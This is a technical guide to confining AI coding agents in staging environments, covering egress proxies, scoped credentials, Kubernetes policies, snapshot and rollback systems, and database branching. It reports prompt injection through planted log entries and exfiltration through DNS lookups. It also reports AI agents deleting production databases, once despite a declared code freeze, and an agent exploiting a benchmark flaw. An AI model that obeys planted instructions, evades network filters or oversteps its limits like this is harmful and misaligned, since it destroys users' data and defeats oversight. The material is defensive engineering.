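### Outgoing traffic

A strong boundary around the container doesn't help if the agent can send a deletion request to a public address, as one did at PocketOS. The team should block all outgoing traffic except to the destinations the task needs. Codex's cloud version initially had no network access. OpenAI later let users choose the allowed sites for each project, because agents often needed to install missing packages. It still recommends allowing only trusted sites and requests that read data without changing it.

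The web container needs network access to the staging database, the staging queue, the payment provider and a source of software packages. If the agent's own program runs in the container, it also needs access to the model provider. The production network and the management API stay blocked, much as Stripe keeps its devboxes away from production. In 2026, several AI laboratories found that supposedly isolated test environments were connected to real systems.

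Basic firewall rules work with numerical addresses, which outside services often change. A team can instead send the traffic through a proxy, an intermediate program that checks the name of each destination. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a microVM that has no network card, so a proxy is its only way to the network. The proxy looks up each name itself, checks the resulting address and connects to that address, so changing where the name points after the check can't redirect the connection. It also refuses private addresses. A staging team's own database and queue normally have private addresses, so the team would have to make an exception for them, and it should name those two instead of allowing the whole private network.

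Another address to block is the cloud provider's metadata service. On many cloud servers, any program can query this service for information about the server, sometimes including temporary credentials for the cloud account. If the server has broad permissions, an agent in the container could obtain credentials with those permissions in a single web request.

Name lookups can also carry data. If the agent looks up a made-up name that contains a customer's email address, whoever runs the domain in that name can receive the address, even if the agent can't connect to the domain. Ghosh cites a case from September 2026 in which an OpenAI agent reached an outside chatbot through name lookups that its network filter didn't cover. The container should therefore be unable to look up outside names itself.

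An allowed destination can still be misused. Ghosh warns that a package service that fetches files on request, such as the one for the Go programming language, can pass on data from the agent's workspace. Staging and production may also use the same address. For example, payment providers often tell test charges from live ones by the key, so a network rule that allows test charges won't prevent a live one if the shop has installed its live key in staging.

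### Credentials that are worth little

The cleanest way to separate staging from production is to give staging its own cloud account. If the agent finds a stray token from that account, it can't use the token to access production unless someone has deliberately granted that access. Within the account, each token should work in only one environment. Upsun, for example, generates new database credentials for each environment it creates, and they work only there.

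A token should also expire soon after the task ends. The shop's tasks take 45 minutes, so a one-hour lifetime is enough. A token left in a file would then be useless the next day. The PocketOS deletion probably wouldn't have happened if the token its agent found had been an expiring one. Expiry wouldn't prevent a mistake during the task, since that deletion took nine seconds.

The agent can use some credentials without holding them. With Ghosh's proxy, the payment provider's test key would work like this:

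1. The team stores the key on the host and specifies the one address it may go to and the one header that may carry it.

2. The container receives a placeholder, a random string that means nothing to the payment provider.

3. When the checkout requests a charge, the web program sends the placeholder where the key would normally go.

4. The proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.

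5. If the placeholder turns up in another header, the proxy blocks the request. The proxy also removes the real key from any reply, so the agent can't learn it from an error message.

The proxy has to decrypt the request to make the replacement, so the container must trust a certificate that the proxy issues. Ghosh restricts this certificate to the destinations that need it. Tracekit Box is an early version, and the published test results are Ghosh's own.

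The proxy keeps the key secret but doesn't reduce what the key can do, so the agent can still create and refund test charges by sending valid requests. The replacement also depends on web requests, while databases generally use their own protocols. For the staging database, the shop would therefore use a short-lived password with only the permissions the task requires.

The agent's token should not permit it to delete volumes, backups or snapshots, because the team will need the backups and snapshots after a mistake. The platform creates the per-task environments and can also delete them. Backups are safest in a separate account that staging credentials can't change. If the hosting company doesn't offer permissions this narrow, the agent should have no management token.

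### The same limits in Kubernetes

Kubernetes uses "namespace" differently, to mean a named section of a cluster (a group of machines that run containers together). A team might create a namespace called "orders-staging" for the agent. This prevents name conflicts and lets the team set permissions for that namespace, but it blocks very little by itself. By default, a container in orders-staging can connect to a container in a production namespace of the same cluster. Containers from both namespaces can also run on the same machine and share its kernel, and storage volumes and machines don't belong to any namespace.

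A role lists what its holder may do within a namespace. The agent's role could allow it to read logs and restart the web program in orders-staging. The team should be careful about letting the agent create containers, since a new container can load any password stored in the namespace, including those the agent's role doesn't let it read directly. A separate rule should forbid privileged containers and mounted host directories. The role should also leave out permission to delete a volume claim, which is a program's request for storage, because deleting the claim often deletes the disk behind it.

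Network policies control traffic between containers and to the outside. The team starts with a policy that blocks all outbound traffic from the agent's container, then allows connections to the database, the queue and the proxy. If the cluster's networking software doesn't support network policies, Kubernetes still accepts the policy, but it has no effect.

Kubernetes also places a credential for its own management API in each container unless the team turns this off. A web program that takes orders doesn't need that credential. Even with all these settings, staging and production share the software that controls the cluster. A separate staging cluster, ideally in the separate cloud account, removes that connection and is easier to check.

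### Instructions planted in staging data

Besides making mistakes, the agent can cause damage by following instructions that someone has hidden in the text it reads, an attack known as prompt injection. In the orders service, for example, a customer could easily write in the delivery-notes field that the fix for a currency error is to download and run a certain script. If the insert fails, the web program writes the note to its error log, which the agent reads to find out what went wrong. If the shop copies production data to staging, old customer records could contain such text too.

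*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested this attack on eight models by hiding commands in realistic cloud logs and error reports. Most entries imitated ordinary repair advice, some with invented reference numbers for company procedures. Each model faced each of 32 attacks five times, and the test software intercepted dangerous commands before they ran. The table gives the share of trials in which the model's first dangerous command was exactly the planted one.

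| Model | Told that it could investigate and fix issues | Told not to carry out fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

The instruction not to carry out fixes worked well for most models, but a staging agent with write access has to carry them out. Sonnet's score of zero means only that it never issued a planted command word for word. It issued some other dangerous command in 19.4% of trials. Opus noticed the attack in 80% of trials but still issued a dangerous command in 15.6%.

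All these models are from April 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may resist better. Shah also had to identify dangerous commands by pattern matching, which is a crude method. But the test also included harmless logs, some of which described completed repairs. Llama issued dangerous commands in 44% of those trials and Opus in 18%, with no attacker involved. An agent that treats a log as instructions can cause damage by repeating a repair that has already been done.

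Shah tested commercial filters from Microsoft and Google. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none, although both detected the same text without the log formatting around it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a related attack, in which specially written requests left misleading monitoring data that led agents to compromise their own clusters. A filter that took account of the data's structure stopped those attacks without reducing normal performance. Relying on a filter alone is still risky, because attackers can try new wording until something gets through.

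Agentic Software Engineering uses the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that has private data, reads untrusted text and can communicate externally. The orders agent meets all three conditions if its database contains real customer data and its network is open. Using invented test data and blocking outgoing traffic would remove two of the conditions, but neither measure would stop a planted instruction to delete a volume. Deletion doesn't require sending data to the attacker, so only the limits on the agent's credentials will prevent it.

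Prasakis therefore designs for a hostile agent, whether an attacker's text or the model's own error made it hostile. This is a sensible rule for staging, because the management API has no information about why the agent sent a request. If the agent's token lacks permission to delete a volume, a request to delete it fails in either case.

### An acceptance test from inside

The team can test these limits before the agent starts, since a written policy doesn't prove that they work. The test is a script that runs inside the agent's container, as the same user and with the same credentials, and attempts the forbidden actions. A script is better for this than the agent, which might decline to try and leave the limits untested. Each attempt targets a decoy or is otherwise harmless if it succeeds.

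| Forbidden action | Decoy | Correct result | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a file on the host | A text file outside the project directory | No such file | The file's contents |
| Ask the Docker daemon for a list of containers | A stopped, empty container | No socket to connect to | Any answer from the daemon |
| Connect to the production network | An empty database server placed there for the test | No connection | "Wrong password" |
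| Contact the metadata service | None needed | No connection | Any answer, including a refusal |
| Look up an unlisted name | A name in a domain that the team owns | No lookup in the domain's records | A recorded lookup, even if the container received an error |
| Delete a volume with the agent's token | An empty volume in each cloud account | Permission denied | Request accepted, even if the deletion can be undone |
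| Delete a backup | A backup of an empty database | Permission denied | Request accepted |
| Send the payment placeholder to another address | A web server that the team runs | The proxy blocks it | The server receives the placeholder or the key |
| Use a token from an earlier task | An empty storage folder | Token expired | The folder's contents |

An error message does not always mean that a defense worked. If the decoy database answers "wrong password", the network route to it is open even though the password failed. A "not found" reply to a deletion request is inconclusive, because the script may have the wrong identifier. The team should use an administrator's account to confirm that the decoy still exists, and check the decoy server's own log for connection attempts. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* likewise counts a network connection made while networking is switched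 off as a breach.

The script must also confirm that its tools work. If the container lacks the program that makes web requests, every network check will fail as required, and the team will wrongly conclude that the firewall blocked the requests. The script should therefore begin with a permitted action of each kind, such as connecting to the staging database. If the team uses gVisor, the script can also confirm that it is running by reading the kernel's startup messages, which gVisor, unlike a plain container, replaces with joke messages of its own.

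As long as the network blocks the production database, the script can't test whether that database would also reject the staging password. The team has to test this separately, by trying the password from a machine that can reach a decoy set up with the production database's accounts.

Ghosh's 13 checks of Tracekit Box take 28.5 seconds, including downloading and starting the system, so a team could run a similar script before every task. If any check gives a wrong or inconclusive result, the script should prevent the agent from starting.

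## Saving and restoring files and running processes

An agent confined to its container can still ruin the copy of staging inside it. The team could rebuild that copy from the image, but would lose useful work, such as reproducing a fault that took twenty minutes to trigger. If the team took a snapshot before the mistake, it can restore the container to that point instead.

### What Git can't undo

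Git, the version-control program that most teams use, stores the files in a repository whenever someone commits them. Suppose the agent decides that the library that formats prices is causing checkout to fail. It installs a newer version of the library, clears a cache of exchange rates and kills the worker, which seems stuck. Checkout still fails, so the agent uses Git to return to the last commit.

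Git restores only the checkout code. It doesn't remove the new library, because the package manager installed it in a system directory outside the repository. It doesn't refill the cache, because teams normally set Git to ignore caches. It also can't restart the worker or recover what the worker held in memory, because Git saves only files.

*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du et al., 2026) reports that two coding agents, SWE-agent and OpenHands, reset their sandboxes with Git, which restores files but not running programs. To recover the programs too, a system can restore the original files and repeat every command the agent has issued since. This took an average of 14.2 seconds per restore in the paper's tests. Copying files took only 4% of that time, and restarting the agent's program and repeating its commands took the rest. Repeating commands is also unreliable in staging, because installing the same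 package an hour later may fetch a different version.

### Saving files in layers

Overlayfs is a Linux filesystem that combines a container's writable layer with the image's read-only layers. When a program edits a file that belongs to the image, overlayfs copies the file into the writable layer and applies the edit to the copy, leaving the original unchanged in the image.

A system can also use a container's filesystem layers to save and restore files without copying any data. To save the files, it makes the current writable layer read-only and adds an empty writable layer on top. To restore them, it removes every layer added since the save.

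Standard overlayfs can't save and restore files under a running program, because Linux fixes the list of layers when it mounts the filesystem and won't unmount it while files are open. Overlayfs may also copy an entire file to change one line. Some filesystems, such as XFS and ZFS, can instead let copies of a file share small blocks of data. *Blockdiff* (Alberti, 2025) reports that an ordinary copy of a 128 GB disk image took 24.5 seconds, while a copy that shared its blocks with the original took 0.008 seconds.

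*Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) presents BranchFS, a layered filesystem that works without root privileges. Creating a branch takes the same time however much data there is, but merging it back takes longer the more the agent has changed. BranchFS saves only files, so it could not restore a killed worker process.

Layers also miss the orders database and the queue, which keep their data on volumes. Each volume needs its own snapshot.

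### Saving a whole disk

A disk snapshot saves the blocks on a virtual machine's disk rather than individual files, so it includes system packages, caches and logs wherever they are.

Alberti works for Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin and runs each session in a virtual machine. On AWS's ordinary virtual servers, Cognition's disk snapshots usually took more than 30 minutes. With its own software, the company cut this to a couple of seconds.

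Cognition's tool, blockdiff, takes snapshots of virtual disks that are stored as files on the host. Each disk file starts out sharing all its blocks with a base image, and the host's filesystem keeps a map of where each block is on the physical drive. Blockdiff compares the virtual disk's map with the base image's map. If both point to the same physical location for a block, that block hasn't changed. The tool saves only the other blocks, which it finds without reading their contents. A 20 GB snapshot takes about 200 ms, compared with 6.5 seconds to read and write that much data.

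These are Cognition's own figures, and the 200 ms covers only taking the snapshot on the host. Copying it to separate storage at the 2 GB per second that Alberti reports would take another ten seconds. If the host's drive failed before the copy finished, both the disk and its snapshot could be lost.

Cognition had earlier tried ZFS snapshots inside the virtual machine, but only for the user's home directory. Like a Git rollback, restoring one of these snapshots left system packages unchanged. In June 2025 the company still hadn't worked out how to replace the disk of a running machine or how to save its memory efficiently.

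### Saving running programs

A process checkpoint saves the state of a running program. CRIU, the usual Linux tool for this, copies the program's memory to disk along with its list of open files and network connections. It can later recreate the program at the same point. If the agent kills the worker, the team can bring it back with the message it was processing, if a checkpoint exists from just before the kill.

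CRIU can save time by copying only the memory that the Linux kernel has marked as changed since the last checkpoint. After a restore, though, the kernel marks all the memory as changed, so the next checkpoint copies everything again. This slows down agents that roll back often. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that clears these marks just before the restored program resumes. This made the first checkpoint after a restore 11 times as fast with 8 GB of changed memory.

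Planarian combines these checkpoints with ZFS snapshots of the container's files. The researchers recorded an agent's commands on nine system-administration tasks and replayed them, taking a snapshot after every command. Planarian added 1% to the completion time, while full checkpoints added 20%. On 16 build and configuration tasks, Planarian added under 3% and full checkpoints added 59%.

A snapshot of a whole microVM saves the machine's entire memory, the state of its virtual devices and its processor's registers, so it includes the kernel and every running program. Firecracker can restore one in as little as 4 ms, or about 10 ms for a full Linux system, according to Brooker's *Lambda Snapstart, and snapshots as a tool for system builders*. The disk needs its own snapshot, taken at the same moment.

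Dong and colleagues compare the common methods. The first five rows below give general ranges, and the last three give averages they measured on one workload. E2B, which they ran on their own server, is a sandbox service for agents that is built on Firecracker.

| Method | Files saved | Running programs saved | Time to save | Time to restore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Git | The repository | No | 0.1–1 s | 0.1–1 s |
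| Copy of a directory | That directory | No | 0.1–10 s | 0.1–10 s |
| New Docker image from the container, then a restart | The container's own files, without its volumes | No | 0.05–10 s | 1–10 s |
| Disk snapshot with Btrfs or LVM | The whole disk | No | 0.01–0.1 s | 0.01–1 s |
| Firecracker memory snapshot | None | Yes | 0.2–2 s | 0.12–0.7 s |
| CRIU with a copy of the files | The copied directory | Yes | 568 ms | 610 ms |
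| E2B | The whole disk | Yes | 1,072 ms | 425 ms |
| DeltaBox | The task's repository | Yes | 10.83 ms | 1.86 ms |

E2B's restore takes 425 ms, far longer than Brooker's 4 ms, partly because the two measurements end at different points. E2B spends 61% of that time waiting for the agent's program to respond after the machine has resumed.

### When files and memory disagree

Restoring files without also restoring the programs that use them can mislead a team. For example, an agent might edit the checkout code to fill in the currency, then restart the web application, which loads the new code into memory. Someone then restores the earlier files but leaves the application running. The checkout test still passes because the fix is in memory, even though it is no longer in the file. The next restart loads the old code, and the fault returns for no apparent reason.

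Restoring memory without the files causes the opposite mismatch. The web program may resume with the old names of page templates that the agent has since renamed, then fail when it tries to open them. Dong and colleagues argue that a system must therefore save and restore files and memory together.

A rollback can also leave the agent's transcript out of date. The transcript still shows that the agent installed the new library, so the agent may blame the library for an error that has another cause. Deleting that part of the transcript would remove the mismatch, but the agent might then repeat the same failed attempt. Guo and colleagues keep the transcript and add a note describing the environment's current state and what happened the last time the agent continued from that state.

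### How DeltaBox saves in milliseconds

DeltaBox is fast because not much changes between one command and the next. In the runs that Dong and colleagues analyzed, the average step changed 12.2% of the memory in use and about 0.005% of the file data. DeltaBox saves a step as follows.

1. It waits until the program that carries out the agent's commands has finished one, so that no file is half-written.

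2. It makes the current file layer read-only and adds a new one. A modified version of overlayfs lets it do this while files are open.

3. It uses "fork", a standard Linux operation, to duplicate the program. The duplicate shares the original's memory until one of them changes it. DeltaBox freezes the duplicate and keeps it as a template.

4. In the background, CRIU writes the program to disk, in case DeltaBox later has to remove the template to free memory.

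To restore the step, DeltaBox stops the current program, switches back to the old list of layers and forks the template. The new program receives no commands until its files and memory are ready.

The researchers tested DeltaBox on tree search, in which an agent tries one repair, returns to an earlier point and tries another. They used bugs from SWE-bench Verified in projects such as Django and SymPy. Each run had 30 rounds and averaged 26.4 saves and 27.8 restores. DeltaBox took 10.83 ms to save and 1.86 ms to restore, and it saved while the agent was waiting for the language model. If DeltaBox had already removed the template, restoring from disk took 9.29 ms.

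At E2B's speeds, the saves and restores in one such run take about 40 seconds in total. In a separate replay of 12 runs, saves and restores accounted for 41.5% of E2B's total time, while DeltaBox added 1 to 2% to the time spent on the model and its commands.

A staging team would gain much less. Ten snapshots and two rollbacks would add about 12 seconds to a 45-minute debugging task at E2B's speeds, which is less than half a percent. The snapshot's contents matter more to the team. DeltaBox doesn't restore files outside the task's repository, so a package that the agent installed elsewhere could survive a rollback. Its fast method also works only for programs with a single thread (one sequence of instructions). DeltaBox relies on CRIU for anything else, including the many web and database servers that run several threads or processes.

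The tests also covered only single sandboxes, not a staging system in which several services exchange data. DeltaBox doesn't undo changes in a remote database. If the agent repaired the orders service inside DeltaBox while the database ran elsewhere, a rollback would restore the code but leave the new order rows in the database.

### Rolling back only after an error

A snapshot is of little use if the system deletes it too early. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) presents a simple system that makes this mistake. The system immediately runs commands that only read, such as listing files, and blocks commands on a list of destructive ones, such as erasing the whole disk. For every other command, it copies the workspace, runs the command and checks the exit code, a number that indicates success or failure. It restores the copy if the command failed and deletes the copy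 if it succeeded.

Yan reports 20 attempts in each of four categories. The system ran all 20 read-only commands, blocked all 20 destructive ones, undid all 20 changes that failed and kept all 20 valid changes. The 80 successes are less impressive than they sound, because the test suite had only ten scenarios and the system would almost certainly block a command already on its list of blocked commands.

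The paper also understates the cost. Installing a package took 4.69 seconds without the system and 6.51 seconds with it. Yan calls this an overhead of 14.5%, but the times give a different figure:

(6.51 − 4.69) / 4.69 = 39%

Copying a 250 MB workspace took most of the extra time. At that rate, copying a 10 GB workspace would add more than a minute to every command that might change something. Yan suggests using ZFS snapshots in a later version, and the test server already had ZFS.

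A more serious fault is that Yan's system relies on exit codes. If the agent deletes the wrong folder of invoices, the delete command still returns a success code, and the system then deletes the only remaining copy. PocketOS's agent also got no error from its mistaken deletion.

The rule can also undo changes the agent needs. A test program normally reports failure when a test fails, which is the intended result when an agent is reproducing a fault. If the test isn't on the read-only list, Yan's system would restore the workspace and remove the log the test had just written. The shop should keep its snapshots until someone has checked the result of the task, whatever the exit codes were.

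### Undoing commands one at a time

A system can record how to reverse each command instead of saving the whole environment. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies this to agents that repair faults in cloud systems. Before an agent changes a Kubernetes object, such as the settings for a group of containers, STRATUS records the object's current state on a stack. To undo a failed repair, it restores the recorded states, starting with the most recent. It refuses commands that it can't reverse or replaces them with ones that it can, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

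STRATUS groups up to 20 commands into one attempt. Before and after each attempt, it calculates a severity score from the number of alerts, broken service guarantees and unhealthy machines. If the score rises or the system crashes, it undoes the whole attempt. Otherwise it keeps the changes, and the agent can try again if the fault remains.

Chen and colleagues tested how much undoing changes helps GPT-4o solve the 13 repair problems in AIOpsLab, a set of simulated cloud failures.

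| Version | Problems solved | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 73 s | 0.16 dollars |
| Several attempts without undoing | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 1,222 s | 0.93 dollars |
| Several attempts, undoing each failure | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 812 s | 0.88 dollars |

Retrying helped very little unless the agent returned to the original state first. According to the researchers, this is because a failed repair often leaves the system harder to fix. The study used only 13 problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain, and current models may solve more problems on their first attempt than GPT-4o did. But a debugging agent in staging faces the same difficulty, since each wrong fix it leaves behind can hide the original fault.

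On a second collection, ITBench, STRATUS solved 50% of 18 problems. In eight problems it exploited a flaw in the benchmark that made the simulated fault disappear once the affected containers restarted. Restarting wouldn't fix a lasting fault such as a wrong setting. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review of the research, recommends that agent systems make their actions reversible, but cites only the work of Chen and colleagues in support.

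In shared staging, reversing only the agent's commands has one clear advantage over restoring a snapshot, because it can leave colleagues' work alone if they and the agent changed different things. Restoring an hour-old snapshot of the whole environment wipes out everything colleagues did in that hour. STRATUS hasn't shown that reversing only one agent's commands is safe, because it allows only one agent to make changes at a time. *Tracking State Footprints* lists undoing one agent's work without disturbing another's as an open research challenge.

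The method also restores less than a snapshot does. If the agent deletes the worker's container, STRATUS can create another from the recorded settings, but the new worker starts with empty memory. STRATUS uses the severity score to determine whether to undo changes. Suppose the agent gets a migration to run by deleting old orders with a command that STRATUS doesn't block. Checkout recovers and the alerts stop, so the score improves and STRATUS doesn't undo the deletion.

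### When to take a snapshot

The most useful snapshot of the orders service is the one taken just after the agent reproduces the checkout failure. The agent can then start every attempted repair from the same broken state. If it installs a library, changes a setting and edits the code before the test passes, it can return to that state and apply only the code change to find out whether the library and the setting were necessary.

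After that, the platform should take a snapshot before any command that changes something outside the repository, such as one that installs a package, kills a process, clears a cache or changes configuration. It should do this automatically, because an agent that doesn't expect its command to cause damage has no reason to ask for a snapshot.

Read-only commands don't need a full snapshot. Dong and colleagues found that read-only steps made up 77% of the save points in a typical run. DeltaBox can skip the full snapshot for these steps, but every part of a command must be on a list of known reading commands for it to count as read-only. DeltaBox still saves any changed files, in case the list is wrong. To return to a skipped step, it restores the last full snapshot and reruns the read-only commands.

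The platform can hide much of the remaining delay by doing this work while the agent waits for the model, as DeltaBox and Planarian do, but it must finish before letting the next command run.

### Making several snapshots agree

The orders service keeps its state in several places, and snapshots taken a few seconds apart can contradict each other. Suppose the platform saves the database at 10:00:00 and the queue at 10:00:02, and a test order arrives in between. The queue's snapshot contains a message about an order that the database's snapshot doesn't have. After a restore, the worker tries to send a confirmation for an order that doesn't exist. If the platform saves the queue first, the restored database contains the order but the restored queue has no message for it.

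Guo and colleagues avoid such contradictions for a single container by stopping all activity during a snapshot. A team could extend their procedure to the shop's four containers.

1. Block new commands from the agent, stop any test traffic and wait for running commands to finish.

2. Let the web program complete its open requests and the worker complete its current message.

3. Freeze the web program, the worker, the database and the queue.

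4. Take a snapshot of each container's files and volumes. If the team also needs the running programs, checkpoint their memory now.

5. Label the snapshots as one set, but only if all of them succeeded.

6. Unfreeze the containers and let the agent continue.

To return to a saved state, the platform stops all four containers, restores every set of files and then restores or restarts the programs. Planarian follows the same order, with the programs last so that they can't change anything during the restore.

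Guo and colleagues haven't tested this proposed extension. Even for one container, their guarantee assumes that nobody else changes the outside services the agent uses. *Tracking State Footprints* notes that researchers have studied coordinated rollback within databases and cloud applications, but not across a mix of files, databases and web services that one agent has changed. A team should therefore practice a restore with a few test orders in progress before relying on this procedure.

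It's simpler to run all four containers inside one virtual machine. Pausing that machine stops them at the same instant, and a snapshot of its memory and disk covers them all. Cognition's customers already run databases and other services inside Devin's virtual machine. But the pause can be long. It takes about 4 seconds per gigabyte of memory, according to E2B's documentation as cited by Dong and colleagues, so a machine with 8 GB would stop for around half a minute. That's acceptable a few times per task but not before every command. If the team needs only the files, it can shut the services down cleanly, save the disk and restart them.

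None of these methods undoes the agent's charges at the payment provider, which the team has to deal with separately.

### What a restored program duplicates

A program restored from a memory snapshot continues as if no time had passed, and several copies can start from the same snapshot. This causes problems for anything that should be unique or happen only once.

Restoring a snapshot can also make a program repeat random numbers. Programs often calculate these numbers from a starting value called a seed. If two copies of the web program start from one snapshot, they have the same seed and may give two different orders the same identifier. This can happen even with a single copy. If the agent places a test order, restores the snapshot and places another, the second order may get the first one's identifier, and the payment provider may reject it as a duplicate. The agent could then spend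 an hour investigating a fault that the rollback caused.

Brooker reports that his colleagues at AWS worked with the developers of Linux, Java and OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, so that their random-number generators take a new seed after a restore. *Benchmarking, Analysis, and Optimization of Serverless Function Snapshots* (2021) warns that generators inside other libraries may remain vulnerable. It adds that copies share the same memory layout, so learning the layout of one helps an attacker to attack another. It suggests taking a new snapshot from time to time.

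Network connections fail more visibly. The web program may resume with a connection that the database closed an hour ago. If there are two copies of the program, both may try to use the same connection. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) explains that common network protocols rely on each client being a single entity. The platform should make every restored program drop its connections and open new ones.

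A restored snapshot may contain tokens that no longer work. The one-hour tokens suggested for the shop will have expired in a snapshot from yesterday, so the platform must supply new ones. Other tokens work only once, and a restored agent may have no record of having used them. *ACRFence* (2026) proposes recording every irreversible call in a log outside the snapshot. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent repeats a call, the system returns the recorded reply instead of sending the call again. If the details differ, such as a payment's recipient, the system blocks the call until someone confirms that a new line of work has begun. If the agent tries to reuse a spent token, the system warns it first.

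A team can avoid most of these problems by restoring only the files and restarting the programs, which then load new seeds, open new connections and read their current credentials. This is enough for the missing currency, because that fault is in the code and the database. The shop needs to save memory only when the fault is in memory, for example when a worker freezes after running for six hours and would take another six to freeze again.

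### How long to keep snapshots

Someone has to delete old snapshots, because the platform may never do so. According to *Safe to Resume?* (2026), E2B keeps them until the user removes them and sets no limit by default. Suppose the shop's agents carry out 40 tasks a day and each task leaves five snapshots of 2 GB (the snapshot figures are invented). The snapshots would take up 400 GB a day, or 100 TB after 250 working days. If each snapshot stores only 50 MB of changes, the total falls to 10 GB a day.

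Storing only changes makes deletion harder, because each snapshot depends on the ones before it. If the team deletes Monday's full snapshot, it can't restore Tuesday's changes. DeltaBox keeps a saved state as long as the agent might still use a later state that depends on it. Long chains of snapshots also take longer to restore, so Planarian makes a new full checkpoint at regular intervals.

Memory snapshots need particular care because they copy passwords and keys from memory to disk. Anyone who can read the snapshot may be able to extract them, even if the team has removed them from every settings file. The placeholder keys described earlier reduce this risk because the container's memory holds them instead of the real keys. If a staging database was copied from production, its snapshots need the same protection as production data.

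The shop's team can reasonably delete the snapshots of individual steps when the task ends, unless the agent changed anything outside its own environment. The team can keep the snapshot of the reproduced fault until the reviewer accepts the fix. On shared staging, it should keep the snapshots of destructive steps for about a week, so that they outlast a weekend.

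## Copying and restoring databases, and effects that cannot be undone

Container snapshots don't include the orders database, because its data is stored on a volume. An agent needs a copy of that database to test changes on, and the team needs one to restore after a mistake. The fastest kind of copy works well for testing but is a poor backup, because it shares storage with the original.

### How a database branch works

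The storage system behind a database branch keeps data in blocks that it never changes after writing them. For each database, it keeps a list of pointers to that database's blocks. To create a branch, it copies the list but not the blocks. When an agent changes a row on the branch, the system writes a new block and updates the branch's list to point to it. The original database's list still points to the old block, so the original doesn't change.

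Suppose the orders database takes up 40 GB (an invented figure) in blocks of 16 MB. The branch starts as a list of 2,560 pointers, which takes up very little space. If the agent changes data in ten blocks, the branch grows by 160 MB.

Replit, a platform on which people build apps with an AI agent, stores data in 16 MB blocks in Google's cloud storage. Programs reach the blocks through a server with its own cache. *Lessons from Replit and Tiger Data on Storage for Agentic Experimentation* (Freedman, 2025) explains the design, though Freedman works for Tiger Data, which sells a rival system. When a program asks for 4 KB that isn't in the cache, the server fetches the whole 16 MB block, which takes tens of milliseconds or more. A 4 KB update can also lead to a 16 MB write.

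Freedman considers this a sensible choice for experiments, where the data in use is small and close together, but a difficult one for databases with scattered reads and writes. If an agent's script updated 1,000 orders in 1,000 different blocks, Replit's design could write 16 GB, while a system with 4 KB blocks, such as Tiger Data's, could write as little as 4 MB. The gap narrows when several changes fall in the same block. Freedman gives read times of about a millisecond for Tiger Data's system, but no benchmark comparing the two. A query on a branch can be slow just because its blocks aren't in the cache, so an agent investigating a slow checkout should run the query more than once before concluding that an index is missing.

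Neon, a company that hosts PostgreSQL databases, stores every change as a difference from the earlier state, so it can start a branch from a past moment as well as from the present. *Replit App History* (Soto, 2025) describes how Replit used this to show a user an app as it was three days earlier. Neon created a branch at that timestamp and started a temporary database server for it, while Replit loaded the code and the agent's memory from the same point. Soto, writing for Neon, says the branch appears "instantly" but gives no measured time.

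### Returning to an earlier state

Neon's *Database versioning with snapshots* recommends taking a snapshot at the start of each agent session and before any change to the database's structure. If a migration then ruins the orders table, a restore works as follows.

1. The platform asks Neon to restore the snapshot.

2. Neon creates a new branch from it.

3. Neon moves the database server's address from the damaged branch to the new one, so the web container needs no new settings. Open connections drop, usually for milliseconds and occasionally for up to a second.

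4. Neon adds "(old)" to the damaged branch's name and keeps the branch until someone deletes it. The team can use it to find out what the migration did.

The platform must make the agent wait until Neon reports that every operation has finished. If the agent connects too early, it can reach the damaged database and might conclude that the restore failed. The platform should also keep its list of snapshots in a separate database, because a restore would otherwise erase the record of every snapshot taken after the one being restored.

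Neon allows snapshots only of root branches, which have no parent. Its paid plans included ten snapshots as of December 2025, when Neon last updated its guide. A team that took one for each of 40 agent tasks a day would soon run out. It's easier to give each task its own branch of the staging database and replace that branch if the agent ruins it.

*Build Checkpoints For Your Agent Using Neon Snapshots* (Landgraf and Soto, 2025) points out that the code must be restored together with the database. If the team restores the orders table to its state before the migration but keeps the repaired checkout code, the web program will try to write to a currency column that no longer exists, and checkout will fail again with a different error.

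### Branches, point-in-time restores and backups

A point-in-time restore uses a continuous history of changes to return a database to a chosen second. A conventional backup is a complete copy from one moment, such as the shop's nightly copy.

| | Database branch | Point-in-time restore | Conventional backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Instant, according to Neon | Very fast with copy-on-write storage, slower if the server has to replay a log of changes | Depends on the size of the database and can take many hours |
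| Data lost | Everything since the branch began | Almost nothing before the mistake, but possibly all good changes after it | Everything since the last backup |
| Independence from the original | None, because they share blocks | Little, because the history is usually in the same account | Good, if the team keeps the copy elsewhere under other credentials |

Replit's *Data recovery* describes typical settings. Customers can restore a database to any point in the last seven days by default, and they can change that period to anything from six hours to 28 days or switch the history off. Replit also offers a daily backup that it keeps for seven to 28 days. After a point-in-time restore, the customer can restore to an earlier time but not a later one, so choosing the wrong timestamp can destroy good data.

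A restore can also discard data the team meant to keep. Replit warns that a restore affects the whole database, even if only one table is missing. Suppose an agent deletes the invoices table in production at 14:30 and someone notices at 17:00. At 20 orders an hour, returning the whole database to 14:30 would lose 50 new orders, and restoring the nightly copy from 02:00 would lose 300. If the team instead creates a branch from just before 14:30 and copies the invoices from it into the live database, it loses no orders. This takes more care, because some of the new orders may refer to invoices, but it should be the team's first choice when the damage is limited to a few tables.

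### The Replit deletion of July 2025

Fast restores help only if people know they exist. In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin was building with it. Lemkin is the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, which puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

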